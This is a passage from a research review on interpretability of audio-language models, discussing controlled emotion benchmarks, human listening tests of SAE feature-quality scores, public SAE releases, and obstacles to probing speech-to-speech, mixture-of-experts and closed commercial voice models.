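Existing emotion corpora aren't suitable because these properties vary together in them. A benchmark would need the same sentence in every combination of the properties. With two levels of each of the four properties, a sentence has $2^4 = 16$ versions. CREMA-D has 91 actors and 12 sentences, so making all 16 versions from one neutral recording of each sentence by each actor would give 17,472 recordings, in which loudness couldn't be predicted from pitch.

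Software can change pitch, volume and speed, but turning up the volume doesn't make a calm voice sound like shouting. Voice quality is harder to change and would probably require a synthesiser or trained speakers. Researchers would have to measure all four properties after each edit and ask listeners whether the result still sounds like a person. The alignment problem would also remain for speaking rate.

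The models may also be unable to answer the questions. Huang and colleagues usually keep only cases in which the unedited model answers correctly. Given Qwen2-Audio's results on SonicBench, most of its correct answers about pitch and loudness would be lucky guesses. Qwen3-Omni would be a better choice.

Such recordings would test features for acoustic properties. Testing a feature for anger would still require matched performances of different emotions, because no fixed setting of the four properties makes a voice angry.

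### A listening study for feature quality

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) tested a monosemanticity score for image features against human judgement in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate it strongly. It uses the whole image collection, whereas AR&D's score compares only the four strongest and four weakest recordings.

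Next, 71 people compared pairs of image sets and chose the set more focused on a single thing. The study had 1,000 questions and used the majority of three answers to each. People agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two scores were nearly equal to 93.5% when they were furthest apart, so the score is useful for large differences but not for small ones. Pach and colleagues have published the data so that others can test new scores.

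Nobody appears to have tested an audio score this way. In such a test, participants would hear two sets of recordings and choose the one with the more consistent delivery. Both sets would have to use the same words, or people might choose the set with the more consistent topic. Listening also takes longer than looking, and an experiment on breathiness would probably need trained listeners, because raters in the VoiceNet study agreed so little about voice quality. The score would need an encoder that recognises tone, which rules out ordinary CLAP.

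### Released features

Researchers who study text models can also start from features that someone else has trained. In *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, along with tools that follow features across several layers. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lets people explore some of the features in a browser. Different groups can therefore apply different checks to the same feature, which is very difficult when each group trains its own SAE.

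Aparin and colleagues' release of SAEs and code for Whisper and HuBERT is the nearest audio equivalent to the Gemma collection. Both sets of SAEs are much smaller than that collection. They cover speech encoders, so they can't show how the language model in Qwen2-Audio processes tone of voice. There appears to be no comparable public collection for the language-model layers of an audio-language model, and no audio counterpart to SAEBench or RAVEL.

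Gemma-4-12B would be a sensible candidate for such a collection, because it accepts audio without a separate encoder and Rahul and colleagues have already probed all its layers. Training would need plenty of expressive speech. Speech might also need more active features per position than text does. When Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs with 50 active features on CosyVoice3, the share of variation explained at layer 20 was 0.08 lower for speech positions than for text positions.

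Google may not do this work. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes that it has made fundamental research on tools such as SAEs a lower priority.

### Models that few researchers have examined

Most of the evidence comes from models that answer in text, have public weights and use every part of the network for every input. Peng and Nuchged left out speech-to-speech models because those models also produce prosody.

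Adapting the checks to Moshi is a bigger obstacle than getting access to its hidden states, which Kuli could edit on a laptop. A researcher has to record the hidden states at every step, track whether the user or the model is speaking, and edit the states while the conversation continues. The fifth check also requires measuring several properties of the generated voice.

Work on text-to-speech shows what those measurements could look like. Koriagin and colleagues raised the average probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791 by editing one SAE feature in CosyVoice3. Editing another feature in one direction increased the average duration of voiced speech from 3.96 seconds to 10.57, and editing it in the other direction reduced the duration to 2.75, apparently without changing the words. A full test would measure laughter, speed and the speaker's apparent gender after each edit, because a laughter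 feature that also slowed the voice would not be specific to laughter.

Mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-Omni are another gap. Each layer of these models contains several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each position. Peng and Nuchged excluded these models because they consider them incompatible with methods that assume a single stream of hidden states. That seems too strict, since the experts normally add their results to one shared hidden state, and other researchers have already read words from Qwen3-Omni's middle layers and blocked its attention.

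Single neurons are harder to interpret in such a model. Suppose the router selects an expert at 10% of positions, and one of that expert's neurons is active at 60% of those. The neuron is then active at 6% of all positions. If angry speech makes the router select the expert twice as often, the neuron will look like an anger neuron even though it is still active at 60% of the positions where its expert is selected. Researchers would need to record which experts the router selects along with the activations, and check whether an edit in one layer changes the selection in later layers.

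Outside researchers can't run any of the eight checks on closed commercial voice models, such as OpenAI's gpt-realtime and Google's Gemini. They can play the models matched recordings and compare the answers, but they can't find or change a feature. Access to the probabilities of possible answers would make those comparisons more sensitive. To use probes and SAEs, researchers would need the hidden states, and for the editing checks they would need a way to alter those states during a run. A company could provide both through a restricted interface without publishing the weights, or run the checks itself on recordings that outside researchers supply.
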